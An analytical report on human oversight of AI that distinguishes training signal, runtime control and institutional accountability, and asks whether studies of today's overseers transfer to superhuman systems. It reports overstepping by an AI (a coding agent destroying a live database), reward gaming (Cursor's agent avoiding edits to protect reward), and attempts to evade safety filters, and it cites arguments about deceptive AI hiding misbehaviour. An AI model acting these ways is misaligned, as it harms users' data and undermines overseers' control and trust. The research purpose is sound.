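# Three roles of human oversight of AI: training signal, runtime control and institutional accountability

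## What human oversight of AI means and why its research value is disputed

Human oversight of AI is deliberate human activity meant to detect and reduce the risks of an AI system. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) build their working definition around two activities, monitoring what the system does and intervening when professional judgement, a set criterion or the law calls for it. They stress that an organisation has to arrange oversight deliberately by appointing someone, training them and giving them the time and power to act. The people it appoints are overseers, as distinct from people who merely use the system. In their hospital example, the users are emergency doctors who look for bleeding in brain scans with an AI tool, and the overseer is a senior radiologist who audits the resulting diagnoses.

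That definition concerns AI systems in use, but researchers who train models use "oversight" more broadly. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) count as oversight any effort to catch harmful behaviour before it spreads through training, testing or deployment. Human oversight in this wider sense covers three jobs: supplying the judgements from which a model learns, approving or stopping its actions while it runs, and holding its developer or deployer to account afterwards. Researchers disagree about how much studying people who do these jobs with today's AI can teach us about overseeing much stronger systems.

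### From raw data to a working agent

To build a general-purpose model, the kind behind a chatbot, developers and hired data workers first gather a very large amount of text, and often images and audio too. They clean this material and filter out what they do not want. The model then learns the patterns in the data during pre-training, which for a language model mostly means predicting the next piece of text. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Nobody grades the model's answers at this stage, and people influence it indirectly, by choosing the data.

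The result, called a base model, has broad knowledge but is not much of an assistant. Developers turn it into one in post-training. The classic recipe is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and it has three steps:

1. The developer trains the model on demonstrations, which are examples of requests with good responses.
2. The model produces several responses to the same request, and people pick the better one. Records of these choices are preference data. From them the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which response a person would prefer.
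3. The reward model scores a great many new responses, and the training procedure adjusts the main model so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

Developers use a reward model because people are too slow to judge everything an AI model produces during training. People can compare only some thousands of responses, so a fairly small number of human choices steers the model's general behavior, including on requests that no judge saw. Commercial developers usually repeat the steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that, in production systems, they keep updating the preference data, the reward models and the safety policies.

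Human comparisons are also no longer the only source of feedback. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or code with tests, developers reward the model for passing the check. Elsewhere they let another AI model do the comparing, sometimes against a written list of principles; *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes this as a way around the bottleneck of human labelling. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a mix of methods for training a model to be helpful and safe, which a program cannot easily verify: automatic checks, scoring rubrics applied by a judge, and reward models calibrated to human judgements. People also evaluated the model regularly between short training runs. They did less of the scoring than in the classic method, but their judgements still set the standard for the reward models. Outsiders cannot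 easily tell how large the human share is across the industry, since most developers publish little about how they build their leading models.

People also take part when the developer tests the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model released in July 2026, describes a fairly typical process. Anthropic hires crowd workers through data-work platforms to choose between responses, evaluate safety and attack the model with adversarial requests. It tested snapshots of the model at several points in training, ran most of the evaluations itself and let some outside bodies run their own. Much of the grading is automatic. To check a later model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, for political even-handedness, Anthropic (2026) gave it 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair asking for the same thing from opposite political sides, and had another Claude model grade the answers. In a test like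 that, people are left to design the test and decide what to do about the scores.

For release, the developer builds the model into a product by adding features such as a chat window, web access and filters that block harmful content. Increasingly, the product is an agent, an AI system that uses tools to act over many steps, for example by running commands or sending email. An agent asked to fix a fault in a program reads the code, makes a plan, changes a file, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. A person may have to approve some of these steps, may watch and step in, or may only read the log afterwards.

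People cannot practically review every AI output. When Anthropic monitored the use of Opus 5 inside the company, fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs showed occasional attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately. At that rate, an overseer reading outputs at random would read more than 10,000, on average, to find one attempt. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, expects automated filters to screen such systems first. In its research agenda, *Cognitive Science*, a human confirms an alarm before anyone takes a costly step in response.

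Some of what users report after a model's release becomes training data for later models. The training data for Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 5.5 included material that users had sent in with feedback or bug reports. A user who complains about a bad answer may therefore slightly influence the next model, even without a formal oversight role.

### Two research traditions

Two groups of researchers study the people in this process, and for a long time they had little to do with each other.

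The older group works in human factors and human-computer interaction, and has studied people supervising machines for decades in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production. Researchers ask whether an operator understands what the system is doing well enough to notice trouble (situation awareness), how much work one person can handle, and what happens when the machine reaches its limits and a human has to take over. A typical experiment gives people a system that is sometimes wrong and measures how many of its errors they catch and how often they overrule it when it is right. In a talk included in the report of a 2025 seminar on AI oversight (*Challenges of Human Oversight*, edited by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), Tim Miller and Liz Sonenberg review this work and conclude that many of the "new" problems in overseeing AI "are not so new at all".

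Alignment research, the younger tradition, grew up around machine learning. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues define its problem as ensuring that AI systems behave in ways that humans prefer. Humans appear in this research mostly as a source of feedback, and the central worry is what happens when the person giving the feedback is less able than the model. An air traffic controller may miss a conflict between two flight paths but would recognise it once a colleague pointed it out. Alignment researchers have to plan for cases where a person examines a bad output with plenty of time and still cannot tell that it is bad.

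Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems on tasks where unaided people cannot reliably judge the result. Most of these methods turn a hard judgement into easier ones, for instance by giving the judge an AI assistant or having two models argue opposite sides.

The term has shifted over the years. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes two definitions. In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues described the problem as making good use of a limited amount of human oversight. By 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues were writing about systems that might outperform their supervisors on most of the skills a task needs. Scarce human time and insufficient human ability are different troubles, and hiring more judges helps only with the first. The same paper reports no documented case of a leading developer using these methods in production, so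 nearly everything known about them comes from experiments. (Some researchers, among them Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, in *Human-AI Complementarity*, prefer the name "amplified oversight" for the same field.)

The two traditions have begun to overlap. Bridgers and colleagues work on alignment, but they describe helping human judges without making them rely too much or too little on the AI as "fundamentally" a problem for human-computer interaction, psychology and related fields. Shi and colleagues test people and models on the same safety questions, an approach that could belong to either tradition.

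### What "superhuman" means

Much of the argument turns on the word "superhuman", which people often use as if it described a machine as a whole. It is more useful as a relative term. A superhuman system is an AI system that outperforms its human overseers on the task they oversee. The same model can be superhuman when a crowd worker checks its code and not when a senior engineer does. AISI's example is a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. For those judges, at that task, the future problem is already here. (They could of course run the code, and a good deal of scalable oversight research is about finding the equivalent of running the code for outputs that nobody can simply try out.)

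By late 2026, AI models outperform most of their overseers on some tasks but not on others. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues) names competition mathematics and coding as domains where AI systems increasingly outdo people. But Anthropic judged in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for its own research scientists and engineers, and it reported in October that Sonnet 5.5 struggled with longer, open-ended research tasks. Such judgements go out of date quickly, and neither of Anthropic's concerns the strongest model available in December, but they show that abilities are uneven even within one company's products.

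The unevenness also appears in the work of oversight itself. Shi and colleagues collected 3,957 questions from eight datasets, on matters such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe, whether a model was being deceptive and whether a statement was true. For each question they took the most common answer of three paid online raters and compared it with the answer of Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models. The raters were right 62.5% of the time and the model 65.3%. But the two were often right about different things:

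| Outcome | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Raters right, model wrong | 12.7% |
| Model right, raters wrong | 15.5% |
| Both right | about 50% |
| Both wrong | about 22% |

The near-tie in overall accuracy means little, because Shi and colleagues deliberately picked datasets on which models did poorly, and the raters were not specialists. The first row is more informative because it shows that, on roughly one question in eight, ordinary people without help caught something that a model with a better overall score had missed. They did comparatively well at spotting deception but comparatively badly on questions about bias and fairness. A model can be better than its overseer on average and still be worse in many individual cases. The overseer is useful in just those cases, provided that someone can tell which they are.

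The computer scientist Boaz Barak writes in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that AI has "arguably" passed the level at which reliable human supervision alone could make it safe. He counts it as good news that alignment has kept improving anyway, partly because models can monitor other models. He presents this view as intuition, and it depends on models not colluding with each other.

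### The dispute

This report uses "human-user research" to mean experiments and field studies of people working with, judging or supervising existing AI systems. Some researchers discount it because they expect future systems to differ too much from those studied. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, complained in 2023 of work on "techniques that might work now but predictably fail to work for superhuman systems", and called alignment a machine-learning problem. Holden Karnofsky, in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, compares today's less capable systems to lab mice and says researchers may learn little from them about future systems. Neither was writing about user studies in particular, but extending their worry to such studies gives the non-transfer argument that findings from human-user research on today's AI will not hold for overseeing superhuman systems.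 Others think the human side of oversight is studied too little. Voudouris and colleagues point out that human judgement enters at every stage of alignment training, from choosing data to watching over agents at work, but its cognitive and social properties remain "strikingly under-examined". Both camps accept that people cannot check everything a stronger model will produce. Aschenbrenner takes this as a reason to look for methods that need less human supervision, while Voudouris and colleagues take it as a reason to find out how human supervision fails and how to strengthen it.

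The dispute is hard to settle in general terms because "people overseeing AI" covers very different work. In one study, crowd workers might judge which of two answers is better. In another, engineers might approve an agent's commands, and in a third, investigators might piece together why a company released a faulty model. A more capable AI would make all of this work harder, but not necessarily in the same way or to the same degree. Assessing a claim that a study of today's users will not transfer therefore requires first identifying which job the human in that study is doing.

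## Three roles and how to tell them apart

In March 2026 the press reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted the database behind a website for courses in data engineering and machine learning. The site's founder, Alexey Grigorev, was using the agent to set up a second site from a new laptop. He manages his servers with Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud infrastructure and keeps a record of what it manages. That record was still on his old laptop. Without it, the agent began to create a hundred resources when Grigorev expected five or six. He stopped the agent and told it to delete the duplicates.

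He describes what came next in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*. He copied the old record across, and the agent unpacked it into the folder where it was working. The agent then suggested that, instead of deleting the duplicates one by one, it could run a single command to destroy everything on record. That sounded sensible to him. But the record now listed the live site, and the command deleted the database along with its backups. (Amazon, which hosted the site, had kept a hidden copy and took a day to bring it back.)

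The same accident could happen at a larger company, where the database holds customer records and three people make judgements that bear on the loss. Months before the accident, a rater working for the model's developer compares pairs of the agent's outputs and prefers those that finish a job in one command. On the day of the accident, an engineer approves the destructive command. Later, an investigator from a public authority examines how the company came to give an agent access to its live database.

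People may use "human in the loop" for either of the first two roles, and sometimes even for the third. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, complain that computer scientists use the phrase for both an annotator who labels training examples and a manager who can overrule a hiring recommendation.

### What the judgement changes

These people are better sorted by what their judgements change. The rater's judgement is a training signal, which a developer uses to change a model's general behaviour. The engineer's judgement is a form of runtime control, in which a human approves, changes or stops a particular action before it takes effect or while it unfolds. The investigator's judgement changes an organisation's conduct. This is institutional accountability, in which people and bodies examine what an AI developer or deployer (the organisation that puts the system to use) did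 and can impose consequences. An examination is not accountability if nobody can impose consequences, though it may still be useful research.

The roles also differ in when the judgement comes relative to the harm. The rater judges long before the harm, when the database may not exist yet. The engineer has perhaps a few seconds to judge before it happens. The investigator judges after the harm is known, though the prospect of an investigation may have made the company more careful beforehand. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) lists that incentive among the benefits of after-the-fact review, along with preventing repeats and warning other firms.

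The roles also differ in what the overseer must understand. A rater has to recognise a good output of a given kind, while an engineer has to know what a particular command will do on a particular machine at that moment. Grigorev, who teaches Terraform, knew what the command does but not which record it would act on, and more expertise in judging code would not have helped him find out.

An investigator has to establish who decided what and what they could have known, but the same facts often support several accounts. Fortune (2026) traced Grigorev's loss to a small set-up mistake on the new laptop. The machine-written summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) attributed it to overreliance and insufficient safeguards. Grigorev blames himself for mentioning the archived record to the agent before checking that the clean-up was finished,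 and for a process that let the agent reach the live database. To choose between such accounts, an investigator needs records and some technical help, but does not need to be a better programmer than the agent.

Finally, the roles differ in how far one mistaken judgement spreads. A single bad rating among thousands barely changes the reward model. But if most raters prefer brisk one-command answers, they make a systematic error, one that adding more raters does not remove, and it reaches every customer through the model. An engineer's mistake spreads as far as the command can reach. Grigorev's reached everything because he kept the test and live versions of his site in one Terraform record. If an investigator blames the engineer when the cause was a bad default setting, that setting stays in place at the company, and possibly at others that take the finding as guidance.

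These three tests describe a role well, but they sometimes point in different directions. What the judgement changes then has to decide.

### Gates, vetoes and rules set in advance

Runtime control mainly takes the form of an approval gate, where an action waits until a human approves it, or a veto, where it proceeds unless a human steps in. Grigorev's session had elements of both. He had switched off the agent's permission prompts, so when it started on the hundred resources while he was still puzzling over the number, he had to use a veto and interrupt it. Before the destroy command, the agent suggested the idea and he went along with it, which has at least the form of a gate. He could also have vetoed that command, since he says he saw it run and did not stop it.

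Baum and Laux base their scheme on this difference. They define a human as "in the loop" if the process can produce no effective decision without that person's contribution, and "on the loop" if the process runs by itself but the person can prevent, modify or override the result. An older and influential scale of automation, by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, puts the two at adjacent levels. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux argue that the human's role changes in kind between those levels. If the engineer is at lunch, for example, an approval gate protects the database but a chance to veto does not. A gate also has a weakness, since a person who approves everything is still formally in the loop.

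Baum and Laux therefore reserve "human oversight" for the on-the-loop position, and only for someone who is systematically prepared to monitor the system and able to step in to substantially reduce its risks. Someone who must click to approve a step before the process can continue is, in that role, part of the process rather than its overseer. The same person can hold both positions, but then has to check work they are helping to carry out. Where a company cannot avoid this, Baum and Laux recommend adding an independent overseer at another level, or tools that show when the operator's judgement departs from an independent benchmark.

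Their narrow use of "oversight" suits a lawyer who wants to know whether a safeguard is real. For sorting research on people and AI, grouping gates and vetoes together as runtime control makes more sense. In both, the overseer decides whether a single action proceeds and has to predict the action's effects. But the two require different kinds of attention, so an experiment on how carefully people read approval requests would be weak evidence of whether they notice trouble unprompted.

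Baum and Laux also divide the on-the-loop position by time:

- In the synchronous mode a person can intervene before a particular output takes effect. The length of the wait does not matter, so someone who reviews a week's decisions in one batch before their release is still working synchronously.
- In the asynchronous mode a person reviews logs or audits afterwards and corrects how the system will run in future.
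- In the anticipatory mode a person sets limits in advance and revises them in the light of experience. Nobody can interrupt a car's emergency braking in time, for example, but someone can adjust how sensitive it is.

They expect the anticipatory mode to still work for agents that act too fast, too opaquely and on too large a scale for anyone to follow.

Synchronous intervention is clearly runtime control. So is a rule set in advance, such as a company's ban on destructive commands in live systems, because it prevents a whole class of actions without changing the model. A badly written rule affects every action it covers, so a mistake in it spreads further than a mistake in a single approval. Grigorev's choice to switch off the permission prompts was a rule of this kind, and arguably more consequential than any single approval he gave that day.

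Asynchronous review can serve any of the three roles. A reviewer who reads last week's logs and narrows the agent's permissions exercises runtime control over its next actions. If the reviewer sends the failures to the developer as training examples, the review supplies a training signal. If the reviewer uses the logs to show a disciplinary board that a team ignored warnings, the review serves institutional accountability.

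Baum and Laux also ask whether each of these people could have reached the same judgement without the machine. Their example is a clinician who oversees an early-warning system in intensive care. After long exposure, her own sense of which patients are in danger follows the system's predictions, even when she overrides an alert, so her check is less independent than it looks. The same could happen to an investigator who knows about an accident only from an AI-written summary.

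### Where other schemes draw the line

Manheim and Homewood use "supervision" as an umbrella term for control and oversight. Control is operational, happens before or during a system's use and aims to prevent failures. Oversight happens afterwards or at the level of policy and governance, and aims to detect failures, repair them and give people incentives to avoid them.

One way to divide the roles is to count training from human feedback as control. A trained model may still be capable of some bad output, but the training keeps it from giving that output, much as a fixed instruction from the developer might. This puts the rater and the engineer on one side and the investigator on the other. The division suits a manager who wants to know which measures can prevent a failure. It is less useful for judging whether a study's findings will hold for stronger systems, because it groups a rater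 comparing two answers with an engineer trying to foresee the effects of a command.

It also separates gates, where the system needs a person's approval, from vetoes, where a person monitors the system in real time and steps in when necessary. Gates belong to control, while vetoes are "active oversight" that sets off a control. Manheim and Homewood admit that such classifications depend on where one draws the boundary of the system. They leave it to management to decide whether a quality inspector at the end of an automated production line is an outside check on the line or a human in a larger loop. Classifying roles by what the person's judgement changes avoids some of this trouble, since the inspector rejects one product wherever management draws the boundary.

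Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into layers. In the real-time layer, people correct or halt single outputs. In the systemic layer, they watch how the system performs over many cases and then retrain it or change the work around it. In the compliance layer, they enforce regulations and contracts. The real-time layer closely matches runtime control. The compliance layer is close to institutional accountability, although the paper's example is someone inside the deploying organisation, a hospital compliance officer who uses patient reports to order that the model be retrained.

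The systemic layer covers more than one of the three roles. A designer who notices a diagnostic tool drifting, collects its errors and retrains it on them supplies a training signal. A hospital committee that restricts the tool to certain groups of patients exercises runtime control through a rule set in advance. Both look at aggregate performance over weeks, so an organisation can reasonably put them in one layer, but their mistakes have different effects. If the designer misreads the errors, the model gets worse wherever the hospital uses it, whereas a badly chosen restriction leaves the model unchanged but gives some patients a tool that does not suit them.

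The schemes place the people in the database example as follows. The engineer appears twice because two of the schemes treat gates and vetoes differently.

| Person | Role | Baum and Laux | Manheim and Homewood | Gaube and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater who scored earlier outputs | Training signal | Outside the scheme | Control | Outside the scheme |
| Engineer whose approval the agent needs | Runtime control | In the loop | Control | Real-time layer |
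| Engineer who watches and can stop the agent | Runtime control | On the loop, synchronous | Active oversight | Real-time layer |
| Investigator who examines the company | Institutional accountability | Outside the scheme | Oversight after the fact | Closest to the compliance layer |

### The role in Article 14

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, headed "Human oversight", concerns runtime control. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*). The people a deployer assigns to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, spot anomalies, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of the temptation to over-rely on it. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output in a particular case and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar.

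Most of these are powers to step in, so they work as vetoes. The article's one strict approval gate is for remote biometric identification, where a deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if the double check is disproportionate under EU or national law.

Baum and Laux compare this with Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which concerns decisions "based solely on automated processing". Many lawyers read Article 22 as requiring a human in the decision process. Baum and Laux argue that a company could satisfy that wording with an employee who approves whatever the machine proposes, whereas Article 14 requires effective oversight. A well-prepared person with a stop button may therefore protect people better than an employee who must approve each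 decision but never refuses. Manheim and Homewood, however, object that EU law assumes without evidence that human oversight is effective, and that it leaves standards bodies to work out what meaningful oversight is.

The duties in Article 14 do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the AI Omnibus, an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July, postponed them. The National Law Review reports that the new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. For high-risk AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

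Neither date is likely to help the engineer in the example, because a coding agent that manages an ordinary company's customer records probably does not count as high-risk. Article 14 does not apply to the rater or the investigator either. The Act covers market surveillance, enforcement and penalties in other chapters.

### Hard cases

One person can hold several roles, which causes little difficulty when each of their judgements can be considered separately. Gaube and colleagues describe a radiologist who uses a diagnostic tool, overrides its mistakes and reports a pattern of errors to others. Grigorev directed the agent, approved its command and then carried out his own inquiry. Afterwards, he switched on deletion protection and set up nightly backups independent of the database. The roles are harder to tell apart when a single judgement changes more than one thing.

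This happens when a developer logs approvals and trains on them. The company behind Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, does something close to this with its autocomplete model, Tab. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the principle with a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion earns the model 0.75, a rejected one costs it 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

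0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

This is positive only when *p* is above 25%, so a model that maximises the reward learns not to make a suggestion when it estimates a lower chance of acceptance. The reward in use is more complicated, but the effect was in the intended direction. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. A programmer who accepts a line of code is therefore deciding about that line and also helping to determine how readily the model offers suggestions to everyone else.

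When an engineer approves a command and the developer later uses that approval to train the model, the approval is both runtime control over the pending action and a training signal. Each role needs its own assessment, because the engineer judged whether the command was safe in that situation, while training treats the approval as a judgment that similar commands are good.

The second use can go wrong even when the first goes well. Cursor turns users' responses into rewards for its coding agent, Composer, and can ship a new version as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Each question may have looked reasonable to the user who received it. Cursor noticed the problem by monitoring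 the share of responses with edits, and changed the reward.

Most people whose clicks are used to train AI have no formal oversight role, and they may not know that they are supplying data. GitHub announced that from 24 April 2026 it would train on outputs from its coding assistant, Copilot, that individual subscribers accept or modify, unless they opt out. It exempted business and enterprise accounts. Approving the same code can therefore supply a training signal from an individual account but not from a business one.

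The people who write a model's principles supply a training signal to the extent that a company trains on those principles, because their judgement then changes the model's general behaviour. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, sets out how its models should behave, and the company describes it as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance. The writers of such a document influence the model more directly than raters do, since a single badly worded principle may affect every answer it applies to, while one rater's odd preference is lost among thousands of others.

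Members of the public can contribute to this. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave, found that they mostly agreed with the document, and changed it on some points where they did not. A regulator or critic could later hold the company to what it published. That would be accountability, but it would rely on the regulator's or critic's judgement and involve no new work by the writers.

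A company's rule for its agent, such as "never touch the live database", can look much like a principle in the Model Spec. By Baum and Laux's test, a rule counts as anticipatory control only if it is aimed at a particular setting of use and people can revise it in light of how the system behaves there. Principles for a model's general behaviour count as design.

Testing before release is hard to assign to one role because the test itself changes nothing. Suppose testers find that the agent tends to choose the most destructive command when someone asks it to tidy up. If the developer trains the tendency away, the testers' judgements have served as a training signal. If the developer makes every deletion wait for approval, it has used the finding to design runtime control. If the testers report to a body that can hold back the release or penalise the developer for going ahead, the test is part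 of institutional accountability.

Manheim and Homewood class adversarial testing as oversight even though it comes before release, and add that oversight meant to prevent a failure needs some form of control. This classification is right for a test used to decide whether to release a system, but it would be misleading for the many tests that developers run only to find what to train on next. A test's role therefore depends on who acts on the result and how, and it has no role in oversight if nobody does.

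A regulator's order to withdraw a model from the market is a form of institutional accountability, even though it also prevents many pending actions. Suppose an agent has repeatedly deleted databases, and an authority orders its developer to withdraw it. The authority examines the developer's conduct and the product's record, and it directs the order at the developer, who must comply or face the consequences. The officials have to judge whether the developer met its obligations and whether the remaining risk is tolerable, but they do not need to know what any particular command would have done. If they get that judgment wrong, they take a useful tool from all its customers or leave a dangerous one in use. An official who used a direct switch to cut off a running agent during an incident would be exercising runtime control.

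A customer's appeal against an automated decision can be runtime control or institutional accountability, depending on whether the decision has already taken effect. If a bank's system proposes to close an account and the bank waits until a human has heard the appeal, the reviewer can still stop the closure, so the appeal is runtime control even if the review takes weeks. If the account is already closed, the reviewer can no longer prevent the harm, and the bank has to answer for what it did and put it right. The appeal then belongs to institutional accountability, at least where the reviewer can compel a remedy. Manheim and Homewood likewise list appeals to human review among the remedies that follow a decision.

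It is not always obvious when a decision takes effect. Baum and Laux cite the SCHUFA case, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. A clerk who later looks at the score and refuses the loan may believe she is controlling the decision before it takes effect, when legally the score may already be the decision.

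## The argument that findings about today's users will not transfer

Few people who make the non-transfer argument set it out in full. Put together from their writings, it has four steps:

1. What a study finds about overseers depends on the gap between their ability and the system's.
2. That gap will grow or change in kind.
3. Findings from before the change will fail after it.
4. Research should therefore serve the situation after the change.

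Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) come closest to making the whole argument in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They imagine a superhuman assistant that writes a million lines of very complicated code. People could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted, whether it is safe to run, or whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly. Training on human feedback works well when the people giving it can tell good behaviour from bad, but when they cannot, it is unclear how the trained model will behave. Burns and colleagues say most earlier alignment research either addressed this difficulty with theory and toy problems or studied people supervising current models without addressing it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a co-author, had already complained about techniques that would predictably fail for superhuman systems.

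Holden Karnofsky gives reasons to expect that findings will not transfer, though he does not go as far as Aschenbrenner. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* uses the example of the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean for years because he hid his doping well. If researchers change a model's training and then notice fewer deceptive answers, the model may have become more honest or better at not getting caught. Karnofsky also uses the example of King Lear, whose daughters flattered him until he gave up the throne. An AI's good behaviour while people can still switch it off is weak evidence of how it would behave if they could not. These worries are about AI systems, but they also apply to studies of overseers, because how much an overseer catches depends on what there is to catch. Karnofsky still considers research on today's systems informative up to a point, and he expects the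 shortage of realistic test subjects to be temporary.

### Learning about future AI from people alone

Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, made nearly the opposite case in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), writing that "the algorithms may change; humans will not." The paper concerns debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge picks the winner. The hope is that the honest side wins even when the judge could not have found the answer alone. No AI system of the time could hold such a debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed having two human experts, one of them lying, argue in front of a lay judge. Researchers would learn which judges, training and rules let the honest expert win, and would apply those lessons once AI systems took over as debaters.

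They expected only fairly modest findings to carry over to advanced AI. They did not count on a result such as "this form of debate finds the truth 90% of the time" holding, but they had more hope for results such as "this structure is reliably better than that one", and for narrowing down the options that researchers would later test with real machines. Even so, they called the generalisation they needed "a hard ask".

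In one of their informal trials, two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, while the judge saw only the rectangles they drew on it and, at the end, a single pixel chosen by each. The honest debater usually won. But a judge could also identify the liar by giving each debater 15 seconds to name as many details of the picture as possible, because people find it hard to invent details quickly. An AI might find this easy, so a judge who relied on the trick could do well in the experiment but fail when one of the debaters was a machine.

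Irving and Askell also suspected that debate corrects the mistakes of judges above a certain ability and amplifies the mistakes of judges below it, though they offered this only as an intuition. If it is right, a modest change in the difficulty of the questions could turn debate from helpful to harmful, which is a strong reason to doubt that findings about today's users will transfer.

People's memory and attention will stay the same, but their habits may change. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (*Lessons from External Review*, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its models lack the ability to scheme against the company, and warns that people scrutinise AI less as they come to trust it. A few years from now, overseers may be long used to systems that are nearly always right, so an experiment on newcomers will not represent them well, whatever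 the system's capabilities.

### Four things that can transfer

Suppose engineers review code written by an agent, and experimenters have planted faults in some of it. Reviewers with a checklist find 60% of the faults, and reviewers without one find 50%. Someone could apply four different things from this study to a stronger agent.

- **A number.** The 60% depends on these faults, these reviewers and this agent, and it is unlikely to survive a change in any of them.
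- **The direction of an effect.** The checklist may go on helping even if it no longer helps by ten points.
- **A mechanism.** Perhaps the checklist works because tired reviewers forget to ask who can access the data. If so, it should keep working against forgetfulness and do nothing about faults that reviewers cannot understand. Knowing the mechanism tells a researcher where to expect the effect to stop.
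- **A research method.** Planting faults and counting how many people find is useful whatever the count turns out to be. It does require someone who knows the right answers, a condition Irving and Askell also set for debate experiments. Experimenters who plant the faults themselves meet it easily, but they only learn about faults that people can think up.

A person who says that the checklist study "won't transfer" could easily be right about the 60% and wrong about everything else.

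### Reweighting a result

Sometimes researchers can adjust a number for a new setting instead of discarding it. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, work out what one has to assume in order to do this. In their simplest example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to know the treatment's effect in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment has the same effect on people of the same age in both cities, the researchers can keep the effect they measured in each age group and reweight it by the ages of New Yorkers. With *P* for Los Angeles and *Q* for New York, the formula is

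*Q*(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ *P*(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) × *Q*(*z*)

where the sum runs over all ages *z*. The left side is the probability of outcome *y* in New York if the researchers give people treatment *x*. On the right, the first factor comes from the trial and the second from New York's population statistics, so nobody has to run another trial.

The same sum works for oversight. The figures here are invented. Call a harm recognisable if the overseer would see it once a colleague pointed it out. Suppose that overseers catch 60% of recognisable harms and 5% of unrecognisable ones, which they stop by luck or on a hunch. If 80% of the harms in a study are recognisable, the overall catch rate is

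0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 5% = 49%

If only 10% of a stronger system's harms are recognisable, it becomes

0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 5% = 10.5%

The overall rate has fallen by almost four-fifths, although the overseers are exactly as good as before at dealing with each kind of harm. A study that reports only the 49% is therefore much less useful for the future than one that reports the two rates behind it.

A change in the mix of harms can also reverse a comparison between two interventions. Suppose a training course raises the catch rate for recognisable harms to 80% and makes no difference to the rate for unrecognisable ones. An AI assistant raises the rate for unrecognisable harms to 20%, but it distracts people slightly, so they catch only 55% of the recognisable ones.

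| Overseers' help | Catch rate when 80% of harms are recognisable | Catch rate when 10% are |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 10.5% |
| Training course | 65% | 12.5% |
| AI assistant | 48% | 23.5% |

In the study, the course appears very effective and the assistant appears not to be worth its cost. With the stronger system, the assistant is nearly twice as good as the course. Irving and Askell's hope that relative results will transfer therefore needs a condition. A finding that one method beats another will hold when the mix of harms changes if the better method does at least as well on every kind of harm, but otherwise the ranking may reverse.

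### When the system adapts

Reweighting assumes that the 60% stays at 60%. In Pearl and Bareinboim's example of how such an assumption can fail, the researchers record people's language skills instead of their ages. Skill rises with age, but New Yorkers might acquire it younger. A New Yorker and an Angeleno with the same skill would then tend to differ in age, and would respond differently to the treatment if the response depends on age rather than skill.

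The category "recognisable" has the same weakness. Suppose that half the recognisable harms in the study are blatant and half are subtle, and that overseers catch 90% of the blatant ones and 30% of the subtle ones, for an average of 60%. Training the system on the overseers' verdicts will tend to remove the blatant harms first, because overseers penalise those most often. If only the subtle ones remain, the catch rate for recognisable harms drops to 30%, and the overall rate in the example falls to 7.5% instead of 10.5%.

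Adaptation also changes the weights. The formula works with age because no treatment changes anyone's age. But overseers who penalise the harms they recognise will reduce the share of harms that are recognisable, so researchers need the share that arises under oversight, not the one measured before it began. To find it, they will usually have to observe the new system being overseen.

This can happen without the system scheming. Cursor's coding agent, for example, learned to put off risky edits because its reward favored doing so.

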